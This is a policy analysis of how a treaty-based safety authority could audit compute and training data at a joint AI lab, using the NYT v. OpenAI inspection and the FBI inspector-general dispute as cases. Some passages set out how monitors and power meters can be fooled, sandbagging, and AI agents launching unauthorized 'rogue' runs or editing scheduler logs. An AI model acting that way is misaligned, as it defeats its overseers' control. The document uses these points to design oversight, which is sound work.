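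The method works only if the recordings contain nothing but declared work. If undeclared work is going on while the inspector makes them, the monitor can learn to treat it as normal and fail to flag it later. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and regularly run some undeclared work to test whether the monitor flags it. An internal authority could do both more easily than a foreign one. But researchers at a frontier lab often start new kinds of job, and each kind would need its own recording, so the method probably suits the part of a cluster that runs finished models better than the part where people experiment. An alarm would also show only that the work differed from the declaration, which could be due to an honest mistake, so it would be a reason to investigate but not yet to halt anything.

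### Proposals for checking what a lab declares

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal, would have chips occasionally save a snapshot of their current weights. Inspectors would then check whether a sample of the snapshots matched the training the lab had reported. Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

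Other researchers have proposed proofs of training. In one version, the lab keeps its checkpoints, its settings and the order in which the model saw the data. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the following checkpoint. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such proofs depend on the operator's cooperation. Proof that a lab carried out its declared run doesn't rule out other runs.

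The proofs are still useful for finding hidden runs, because they show how much computing the declared work really took. Suppose a lab exaggerates the cost of 5% of the segments in a declared run to cover time spent on something else. If the authority repeats $k$ segments chosen at random, its chance of picking at least one exaggerated segment is

$$1-0.95^k$$

If a lab hides an undeclared training run by inventing 5% of the segments in its declared runs, an authority that reruns 60 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one invented segment. If the lab instead overstates the compute used in every segment by 5%, the authority can detect this by rerunning any segment, but it has to use the same type of chip and measure the compute to within less than 5%.

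The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring inside them was ready.

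This agreement would make a frontier joint lab illegal, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. The lab's founders could still follow MIRI's proposed order of finding the chips first and then asking what each is doing. The authority would keep a register of every chip the lab owned or rented, and management would have to account for how each one's time was used.

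### How exact the accounts must be

Compute accounting means comparing the work a cluster did with the work its declared jobs explain. Take a cluster of $N$ = 100,000 accelerators, each able to do $r = 10^{15}$ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve a share $u$ = 40% of this peak, called their utilization. Over $T$ seconds, the cluster does

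$$W = NruT$$

operations. That comes to about $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ in 30 days and $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ in 90 days. If the declared jobs leave 5% of the 90-day total unexplained, the gap is about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at $2 \times 10^{25}$, so a gap that sounds small could contain a run more than three-quarters that size.

To rule out a hidden run of $R$ operations, the authority must keep the unexplained share below $R/W$.

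| Run to rule out | Largest unexplained share over 90 days | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ (reporting threshold in a US order of 2023, since revoked) | 32% | 29 days |
| $2 \times 10^{25}$ (GPT-4) | 6.4% | 6 days |
| $4 \times 10^{24}$ (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3% | 28 hours |
| $10^{24}$ (MIRI's ban) | 0.32% | 7 hours |
| $10^{22}$ (MIRI's threshold for monitoring) | 0.0032% | 4 minutes |

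These shares matter most if hidden work is spread thinly over chips that are also doing declared work. A run with 5,000 chips to itself would be easier to find, because their racks would be drawing power while the chips had no declared job. The authority should therefore keep accounts by chip and by hour as well as for the whole cluster.

Utilization is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the lab says its declared jobs run at 40% of peak but they run at 42%, they finish sooner than reported and leave nearly 5% of the chips' time free. An authority that accepted the lab's figure could miss all of that time, so it would have to measure utilization itself by repeating some of the work.

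A power meter can't replace these measurements. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, so very different amounts of work can use the same amount of energy. In experiments on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of a chip's peak capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain. Their upper limit for work that could be hidden from a meter is 116% of peak, which exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

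Repeating the declared work would lower this limit to 34%, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking the clock speed is ready for use. With several further assumptions, including some about what kind of work is hidden, the limit falls to 5.9%. In the example cluster, 5.9% of peak over 90 days is about $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly three times the unexplained 5%. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues did not extend their calculation to a whole facility.

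Longer accounting periods help with some errors. Suppose each day's total is off by a random amount, typically 5% of the day's work. Over 90 days, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

$$\frac{5\%}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.5\%$$

or about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An error that always goes in the same direction doesn't shrink, and a lab that consistently misreported its efficiency would produce this kind. The authority could look for it by running jobs of known size and checking whether the accounts record them correctly.

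If a gap remains, the authority may be unable to order a halt, because a halt has to name a run and the authority may not know which run it is looking for. The treaty could let the authority freeze new jobs on the affected chips until management explains the gap, and let inspectors examine those chips without notice, as nuclear inspectors sometimes can. The freeze should be easy to lift, because a 5% gap might also come from faulty chips or careless records.

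### Small runs and runs that AI agents start

Even a perfect account of the large runs would miss some dangerous small ones. In a day, eight of the example's accelerators do about $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a millionth of what the cluster does in 90 days. That can be enough to fine-tune a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In the UK's sandbagging game, training on a single example restored hidden abilities. The classifiers also did worst on fine-tuning.

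To find small fine-tuning runs, the authority would do better to monitor access to model weights than chip use. Fine-tuning a frontier model requires loading its weights, and it produces either a new set of weights or a small file that modifies the old ones. The storage system could block any job without a registration number from loading frontier weights, and the authority could check afterward what each job had saved. Engineers run many small experiments a day and would object to filling in a form for each one, so the scheduler could register most jobs automatically and the authority could examine a sample.

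The lab should have to declare any job, however small, that changes a frontier model's weights, and any job that uses more than a set amount of computing, whatever the lab calls it. This rule does not depend on the distinction between training and inference, which Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* may become unreliable as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models do more computing while they answer. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates its attempts through inference.

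AI agents could also start a training run that no manager had approved. METR assessed four companies in early 2026 and concluded that the agents working inside them could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but expected this to change within months. METR was assessing unauthorized agents rather than unauthorized training, but an agent with permission to launch jobs on a cluster can launch a fine-tuning job as easily as any other.

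Staff reports would help little, since it is possible that no employee knew about the run. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to change the scheduler's log, which is another reason for the authority to keep its own copy. The lab could require a named person to approve any job that changes a frontier model's weights. The authority could then question that person about the job, and could treat any such job without a named approver as undeclared from the moment it started.

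## Inspecting training data under court order in New York Times v. OpenAI

Once a safety authority knows which runs exist, it has to find out what the model is learning from each one, and much of the evidence is in the training data. The data might include instructions for making a virus more dangerous, or documents that someone planted to give the model a backdoor. They might also include the questions from a safety test, so that the model's score partly measures its memory. The reinforcement learning records, which Apollo Research wants assessors to examine, show what behavior the training rewarded.

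One inspection of a frontier lab's training data is unusually well documented because it took place during a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and several other publishers also sued. The publishers had to search for their articles in data that only OpenAI held, but they already had the exact text they were looking for. A safety authority would have that only for some searches, such as one for leaked test questions. Planted documents are much harder to find because an inspector may not know what text they contain.

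### The inspection protocol

OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect its training data instead of searching it for them. The two sides agreed on terms in October 2024, and a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved them in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). A safety authority would need broader rights than the publishers received on almost every point.

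| | What the publishers got | What a safety authority would need |
|---|---|---|
| Place and hours | OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure site it chose, in business hours, with overnight searches by arrangement | Entry at any hour to every site that stores training data |
| Notice | Five days before an inspection, five business days to name a new inspector | No notice for inspectors whom the lab's governing council has vetted |
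| Machines | A laptop from OpenAI, connected to a computer that held the data | Its own machines inside the lab |
| Software | Requests seven days ahead, which OpenAI could reasonably refuse | Any tool that passes a security check |
| Notes | Match counts, file sizes and descriptions of files, but no copied text | Copied passages, stored inside the lab |
| Extracts | Limited portions for court papers, if OpenAI did not object | Immediate copies, with objections heard afterward |

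The rule on extracts would cause the most trouble in a dispute over halting a training run. OpenAI had seven business days to produce a passage or object to the request. If it objected, the two sides had another three business days to discuss it before the publishers could go to the judge. An argument about a single page could therefore take two weeks to reach her, while the training run continued.

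Other parts of the protocol are worth copying. Inspectors left their phones and cameras outside. OpenAI could watch them only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. It also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby where they could talk and use the internet. Only people cleared for "attorneys' eyes only" material could see the data, a clearance that a party's own executives generally don't get. Microsoft's *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) also provided for a secure room and a secured laptop.

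The protocol defined training data as whatever OpenAI had used to train the relevant models. In its formal answers to the publishers, OpenAI had offered only the pre-training data for ChatGPT's models that it could find "after a reasonable search". Pre-training data may be most of what plaintiffs need in a copyright case, but a safety authority given only this data would not see what reinforcement learning had rewarded.

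### The first weeks of searching

The publishers, called the News Plaintiffs in court papers, asked for information about the training data in February 2024 and began inspecting it in October. OpenAI says it had made the data available in early June and that the final inspection protocol was much the same as the one it had offered months earlier.

In a joint letter to the court on 1 November, the News Plaintiffs reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and were "nowhere near done". They had found millions of their works but did not know how many more there were. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

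OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had probably caused the disruptions by overwhelming the file system with badly formed searches. It said it had installed hundreds of software tools for them, but that they had also asked for mapping and audio programs, and for some programs that do not exist. It also said other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly.

It is hard to tell from the letter who was right about the crashes. Both sides were new to the work, and the data was several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, too much for anyone to read. A safety authority could avoid some of these problems by building and testing its search system before the first training run, when nobody yet has a reason to obstruct it.

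The publishers wanted the court to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had used. OpenAI objected that they were asking about nearly 20 million works, which by its count came to almost 500 million separate requests. An inspector would save a lot of time by asking the lab for the answer, but she would then need to check a sample of the answers herself.

### The erased search results

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) set aside for the inspection. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not its original folders and file names. According to a letter that MediaPost quotes, the publishers considered the recovered data unreliable but had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

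*OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that OpenAI disputed this account, saying that the publishers had requested the change to the machine's configuration and that no files were lost. Even if that is right, the inspectors' work was stored on equipment that OpenAI administered, and ordinary maintenance was enough to damage that work. The protocol let the inspectors take notes home at the end of each day, but not search results that contained training data. A safety authority should keep its search results, like its copy of the logs, in storage that the lab's engineers can't change.

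### What OpenAI could already search

After the erasure, the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools" to search the training data efficiently. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was false and that OpenAI had already built tools to look for their articles as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block the copying of protected text. Their evidence, much of it blacked out in the public version, comes largely from the second deposition of an OpenAI witness, which the judge ordered after finding him poorly prepared for the first.

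OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" with their sanctions motion, and points to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

The publishers also describe a dispute over 78 million ChatGPT conversations that Project Giraffe had collected. For months OpenAI opposed handing them over, then said in May 2026 that they had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had not recognized the dataset. The protocol required a directory with brief descriptions of the data, but an inspector facing hundreds of terabytes needs to know what each dataset was for and who used it. She also needs to question the engineers who built the lab's search tools, because she can't ask to use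 a tool she doesn't know exists.

### The dispute over user conversations

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, its stored conversations with users, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep all logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. OpenAI (2025) objected that this threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

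The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI no longer had to preserve logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with personal details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' works (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. In December, OpenAI (2025) objected that this would expose 20 million private conversations.

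Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He held that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no precedent that required a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

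A safety authority could use much of this reasoning. It could start with a sample with names removed and ask for an identity only when a finding depends on it. It should also choose the sample itself, because a lab that hands over only what it considers relevant is deciding part of the question the authority is investigating.

Removing personal details gave OpenAI another way to limit what the publishers saw. It used an AI tool to make about 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation, in the sample it delivered in December. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. It had also replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, according to the publishers, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. A joint lab could have names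 removed by a privacy office that answers to the governing council, since management may benefit from removing too much.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. Under US procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it to keep it from the other side. The founders of a joint lab could adopt a version of this rule that keeps a halt in force if the lab has deleted the records needed to review it.

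In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In September, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The two figures measure different things, and the publishers say OpenAI's deletions skewed the sample it used for its count. Also in September, the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The case was still pending in November, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé*.

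### Training data shared with governments

Developers may also share training data without a court order, but the public evidence is thin. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to models, classifiers and training data, but does not specify which data or how much. Its more detailed list of what OpenAI gave the UK institute includes prototypes of safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy guidance, but no training data. The report is therefore weak evidence that either body could search a full training set, since the data may have been a small set used to train a safety filter.

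### Licenses

A license for a news archive or a scientific database may bar the lab from showing the contents to third parties. A safety authority inside the lab might not count as a third party, because it is part of the organization that holds the license. But some licenses limit use to a named team or purpose. An outside specialist the authority hired would probably be a third party under most licenses.

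The lab's procurement rules could require an access clause in every data license. The clause should let the authority and its contractors search, copy and keep the data for safety work, and keep applying after the license expires, since the authority may need to investigate a model years after the lab trained it. Existing licenses are harder to change because the supplier would have to agree. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosure that the law requires, so an access right in the constituent treaty could help if the member states also wrote it into their national law.

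### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much of the personal data in a training set, including material people posted publicly. It generally requires a legal basis for each use, and data collected for one purpose can't be freely used for another. One possible basis is a public-interest task, which must be set out in EU or national law. The members could therefore pass a law that makes examining training data for safety such a task and bans using what inspectors find for unrelated purposes such as tax or immigration enforcement. Health records and other sensitive data would need extra safeguards.

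The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to international organizations, which it defines to include bodies that two or more countries set up by agreement. A joint lab founded by treaty would fit this definition, so a European company might need a legal route for sending it personal data even if the lab was in Europe. One route is a decision by the European Commission that the organization protects data adequately. The Commission made its first such decision for an international organization, the European Patent Organisation, in July 2025. Without such a decision, the lab could rely on a binding agreement between public bodies that gives people enforceable rights. The GDPR also has an exception for important reasons of public interest, but it is a poor basis for routine transfers.

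If the lab already holds the data lawfully, letting its own safety authority read the data need not involve another transfer. Sending the evidence to a member government outside the EU could involve one, because the rules also cover onward transfers. The authority could usually avoid such a transfer by sending only its conclusions and a few passages with names removed, and letting government representatives read the rest at the lab.

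### Data that must stay in one country

Some countries restrict the movement of health, government or security data because of where the data come from. For example, a US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the access that people and companies linked to certain countries, including China and Russia, have to large collections of Americans' health, genetic and other sensitive data. It also covers some data related to the US government. The rule exempts transactions required or authorized by an international agreement that binds the United States, so a joint lab's treaty might permit such access.

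Where no such exemption exists, the authority's inspectors could search the data in the country that holds them and take away only the results, much as the publishers could note the number of matches without copying any text. If the state would not admit inspectors, a secure enclave could enforce the same limit. Match counts would be enough to show that a test question was in the training data, but inspectors would have to read the documents to judge whether they were dangerous. The authority would need separate terms for secrets under originator control.

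The treaty would also have to guarantee entry to inspectors of any member nationality. Otherwise, a state could comply by admitting only its own citizens, and the other members would have to trust its account of the data. If a state insisted on that restriction, the lab could decline to train on the data.

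## The US inspectors general and the FBI's refusal of records

The publishers who sued OpenAI were outsiders and needed a judge to order access to its files. A safety authority would be part of the lab it oversees, as US inspectors general are part of their agencies. The Inspector General Act of 1978 put an inspector general inside many federal agencies to audit their work, investigate misconduct and report serious problems to the agency head and Congress. The agency head supervises the inspector general but generally can't stop an audit or investigation.

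An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them, and the Act bars agencies from giving her any part in running their programs. An agency that withholds records from her can therefore delay a report. A lab that withheld records from a safety authority could keep a training run going, so it would have more to gain from refusing.

The 1978 Act authorized each inspector general "to have access to all records" and other material available to her agency that relate to the programs she oversees. In 2010 the FBI began to dispute what "all" meant, and Congress settled the question in 2016.

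### How the FBI delayed its inspector general

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, whose inspector general was Michael Horowitz for most of the dispute. According to his *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (Horowitz, 2015), the department had never questioned his office's legal right to its documents before 2010. The office had received some of the department's most sensitive files, including those for its reviews of the September 11 attacks and of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. The FBI reportedly gave the office routine access from 2001 through 2009 and then abruptly reversed its policy, according to a bipartisan letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2014).

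FBI lawyers objected to releasing wiretaps, certain credit records, and evidence heard by grand juries, which decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges. The FBI had obtained the credit records through national security letters, written demands it can send to companies in terrorism and spying cases. Its lawyers also listed about ten other categories that might be off limits, including medical files and anything covered by a nondisclosure agreement. An AI lab signs nondisclosure agreements with nearly every supplier, so that exception alone could cover much of what a safety authority needs.

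The objections led the FBI to start screening records before each release. In a review of how the department detained material witnesses (people held so that they will testify) in terrorism cases, the FBI would not hand over case files until it had checked them page by page and removed anything it considered legally sensitive (The Washington Times, 2014). Horowitz's office complained that this gave the agency under review control over what its reviewers saw.

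The department's leaders then added a procedure that let the attorney general or his deputy release the three kinds of record if he found that the inspector general's review would help him do his own job. They granted permission every time. At a hearing in September 2014, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice?* (2014), Representative John Conyers praised both men for overruling the FBI but didn't want oversight to depend on whoever held their posts next.

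Horowitz told Congress that the delays lasted "sometimes months on end". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015) gives dates for several reviews, including two in which the department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held back material. The FBI figures below run from the day the office reported each refusal to Congress until 15 June 2015, when the FBI still had not provided everything, so the full delays were longer.

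| Review | Agency that withheld records | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| The DEA's confidential sources | DEA | About 2 months |
| The DEA's use of administrative subpoenas | DEA | About 1 month |
| Two cases of alleged retaliation against FBI whistleblowers | FBI | 132 days |
| The DEA's use of administrative subpoenas | FBI | 116 days |
| The FBI's use of bulk telephone records | FBI | 110 days |
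| The FBI's security clearance decisions | FBI | 103 days |

Every FBI delay in the table would have outlasted a 90-day training run. By mid-June the FBI had produced the outstanding documents in four of the five reviews, with some passages blacked out. A partial release can hinder a review almost as much as a refusal, because the reviewers can't tell whether the missing passages would change their conclusions.

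The office also lost witnesses because of delays. Horowitz said that officials under review had sometimes retired or left before a report was finished, according to Fox News' *Watchdog complains of Justice Dept interference in probes*. The delays seem to have affected harmless material too, since he told the House committee that in two audits his staff had trouble getting organizational charts on time.

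The Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by department lawyers and is less independent of the department's leadership than the inspector general is, kept receiving the same kinds of records without objection. Horowitz presumed that the inspector general's legal independence made the department less willing to share records with his office. A joint lab's management might likewise be more open with its own risk team than with the safety authority, which is another reason for the treaty to adopt the parity rule that Apollo Research proposed for outside evaluators.

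### A funding ban that worked on one agency

In December 2014, Congress tried to end the dispute through the budget. Section 218 of the department's appropriations act barred it from spending money to deny the inspector general timely access, and required him to report any violation within five days. Within days of hearing about the ban from Horowitz, the DEA agreed to hand over the material it had been withholding.

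The FBI did not change its position. In February and March 2015, Horowitz's office sent Congress four letters about the FBI's refusals. The FBI responded by producing some records and raising new objections to others, such as those that could identify its human sources. The department asked Congress to drop the ban from the next year's budget.

The two agencies probably behaved differently because their legal positions differed. In the subpoena review, the DEA had given no legitimate reason for its redactions, according to the inspector general's office, so it had little basis for resisting once Congress attached a penalty. The FBI believed that other laws forbade the disclosures, and some of those laws carry criminal penalties. A financial penalty in a joint lab's treaty might overcome simple reluctance, but it would work poorly on a manager who thinks that handing over a file would be a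 crime.

### Whether "all records" meant all

In May 2014, after a 2011 request had produced no result, the department's leaders asked its Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, to settle the question. Fourteen months later, the office's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information Protected* (2015) concluded that the three secrecy laws limited what the inspector general could see, regardless of what the 1978 Act meant by "all".

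The inspector general's side argued that "all records" includes secret ones. It also noted that the 1978 Act made requests to other agencies subject to "any existing statutory restriction". Congress had left those words out of the rule for an inspector general's own agency, which suggested that it wanted no such limit there. Congress had also created a formal procedure for the attorney general to block the Justice Department's inspector general in sensitive matters, which required him to give written reasons, with a copy to Congress. Horowitz argued that the department should use that procedure if it wanted to withhold something, and said that Attorney General Eric Holder had never done so during his tenure.

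Past practice also supported the inspector general. In 1998 and 1999, two federal judges had accepted, at the Justice Department's request, that his office's lawyers could receive grand jury material. The credit records raised a further problem because the inspector general was checking whether the FBI respected the limits on sharing them, which exist to protect people's privacy.

The Office of Legal Counsel called these arguments "substantial" but relied on two rules for reading statutes. First, courts do not assume that Congress has lifted strict secrecy unless it clearly says so. For example, the office had earlier concluded that grand jury secrecy still applied to the head of the CIA, even though a law entitled him to see "all intelligence related to the national security". Second, a specific law generally prevails over a general one. The secrecy laws covered narrow types of information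 and listed who could see it and for what purpose, while the 1978 Act covered records of every kind.

It also had evidence of what Congress intended. The Senate committee's report on the 1978 bill described the access right as "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes". The House had passed a version that would have let inspectors general bypass some Privacy Act limits, but the Senate removed that provision. Congress had added the attorney general's blocking power ten years later, and that power covered different information from the secrecy laws, so it revealed little about what "all" had meant in 1978.

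The Office of Legal Counsel found that exceptions in the secrecy laws would still allow disclosure in most of the inspector general's reviews. A department lawyer could release grand jury evidence if she judged that it would help her enforce criminal law, which included supervising how others enforced it. The exceptions would not cover a routine financial audit or a review of civil cases with little connection to criminal enforcement.

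This is a defensible reading of the 1978 text, and the Senate report's support for it is hard to dismiss. The House report supports the opposite reading. Conyers, who had voted for the Act in 1978, quoted its statement that each inspector general was to have "access to all records, documents, et cetera" available to her agency. But the two chambers explained the same words differently, so it is difficult to say that Congress had clearly lifted the secrecy laws.

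The practical result was much worse than the legal reasoning. The exceptions depended on whether a review would help the officials being reviewed, and those officials decided whether it would. In *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Seibler write that the opinion let officials withhold information "at their discretion". The opinion did not go that far, because it expressly left open whether the department could withhold records it was legally free to share, but the phrase fairly describes an arrangement in which the inspector general had to persuade an official each time.

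Horowitz also worried that lawyers at other agencies could try the same argument with any statute that limits disclosure, and preliminary research had found more than 1,000 of them. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already had to abandon an audit because the department's lawyers thought that showing her office the records might break another law. Horowitz expected employees to become more guarded too, since an agency could later call a disclosure improper and use it to punish a whistleblower.

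A joint lab would face this problem from its first day. A treaty clause granting access to "all records" would be a general rule, while export controls, privacy laws, data licenses and secrecy agreements between governments are specific rules about particular information. International lawyers also commonly prefer specific rules to general ones, so the lab's lawyers could accept the access clause and still refuse to hand over records covered by the specific rules.

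An oversight office may be refused records even when it belongs to the same organization as the unit that holds them. The law on credit records barred the FBI from sharing them "outside of the Federal Bureau of Investigation", with a few exceptions. Horowitz's office argued that it belonged to the same department as the FBI, but the Office of Legal Counsel replied that it was not part of the FBI. A data license that restricts access to a lab's "research division" could exclude the lab's safety authority in the same way.

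### How Congress rewrote the clause

Section 218 failed because it didn't mention the secrecy laws. It referred to the "plain language" of the 1978 Act, whose meaning the two sides disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel found Horowitz's reading of the ban "plausible" but not clear enough to override the secrecy laws.

Congress used stronger wording in the next year's budget. The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier read "all" narrowly, but in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) it accepted that the new wording overrode all three secrecy laws, and that the department "may (and must)" disregard their limits when answering the inspector general. The rule lasted only until the end of the fiscal year.

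Congress made the change permanent in December 2016. The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* gives inspectors general access to their agencies' records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless an act of Congress expressly refers to the inspector general and limits her right of access. An agency that relies on a secrecy law must now show that its wording applies to the inspector general, whereas before 2016 she had to find wording that showed her right of access overrode that law.

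The requirement to name the inspector general is probably more useful than the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Office of Legal Counsel warned in 2015 that even such a phrase might not always override a detailed secrecy law. With the naming rule, nobody has to weigh one statute against another. A legislator who wants to keep something from inspectors general has to write that into the law, where other legislators can see it and object.

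A joint lab's treaty could copy this rule by providing that no law, contract or internal policy limits the safety authority's access unless the treaty names the authority and sets the limit. Member states would have to change their laws to match, since a host state's prosecutor could otherwise charge an engineer who handed over a restricted file. States that wanted to protect certain secrets would have to negotiate exceptions openly before joining.

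### The clause since 2016, part by part

The right covers records "or other materials available to" the agency that relate to its programs. "Other materials" is broad enough to have remained useful when agencies moved from paper to databases. "Available to" is weaker, because an agency could argue that logs on a contractor's servers are not available to it. The Act also does not specify who decides whether a record relates to a program, and after 2010 agencies had begun deciding this themselves. A right to records would also be too narrow for a safety authority, because access to files about a model does not include permission to run tests on it. The treaty should list the weights and live systems separately from records, and let the authority decide what is relevant.

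The 2016 Act added the word "timely" but set no number of days. An inspector general can complain about delays, but an agency can always say that a careful review takes time. The Act does set a deadline for requests for grand jury evidence. When the inspector general of an agency other than the Justice Department asks for it, the attorney general has 15 days to decide and must agree unless he finds one of five specified harms, such as exposing a confidential source. The Justice Department's own inspector general is exempt from this procedure. Fifteen days is quick for a government department, but a lab's training run can pass several checkpoints in that time. A lab's safety authority should therefore receive routine records automatically, and the deadline for other records should be set in hours.

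The Act does not provide an independent judge or arbitrator when an agency refuses an inspector general's request, so in practice government lawyers decide. In the FBI dispute, the lawyers worked for the same department as the FBI and reported to the same attorney general. This doesn't mean they reasoned in bad faith, and their 2016 opinion went against the FBI's position. But they had no deadline, and the FBI kept the disputed records while they deliberated. The rules for a joint lab could name an arbitrator in advance and require the lab to hand over the records while she decides.

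Congress relies heavily on being notified of disputes over access. An inspector general's regular reports must now describe any case in which the agency resisted oversight or significantly delayed access, along with the agency's justification. An attorney general who refuses another inspector general's request for grand jury evidence must explain the refusal to several committees of Congress within 30 days. The FBI dispute suggests that notification works slowly. The four letters in early 2015 had not secured the release of the withheld passages by June, but they helped build the case for the 2016 Act. A safety authority in a dispute over a live training run would need a governing council that could meet within days and order the lab to comply.

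An inspector general can subpoena documents held outside the government, such as a contractor's accounts. She can take sworn testimony from willing witnesses but generally can't subpoena it. Agencies can order current employees to cooperate but not former ones, which is why the retirements Horowitz described were so damaging. A lab could obstruct an inquiry in the same way by delaying the records until the engineers who understood them had taken jobs elsewhere. Employment contracts at a joint lab could require staff to answer the authority's questions for a few years after they leave.

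The Act's access clause also does not allow an inspector general to publish information that another law protects. A joint lab would be sensible to copy this limit, because member states will more readily let the authority read secrets if they know that reading them gives it no right to release them.

### When a department head can stop an inquiry

Congress left one large exception in place. The attorney general can prohibit an audit or investigation to protect information about undercover operations, ongoing cases or serious threats to national security, or to prevent significant harm to the national interest. The heads of several other departments, including Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security, have similar powers. The 2016 Act widened these powers by letting the officials bar an inspector general from seeing particular information, as well as from carrying out an inquiry. It also gave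 the energy secretary a new power to withhold nuclear weapons data and intelligence.

Officials who use these powers must follow a procedure. The energy secretary, for example, must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general must send Congress a statement within 30 days of receiving them. Congress therefore learns of a refusal, and a senior official is on record as having made it. That may explain why Holder never used his version of the power while FBI lawyers repeatedly raised informal objections, which needed neither the attorney general's signature nor notice to Congress.

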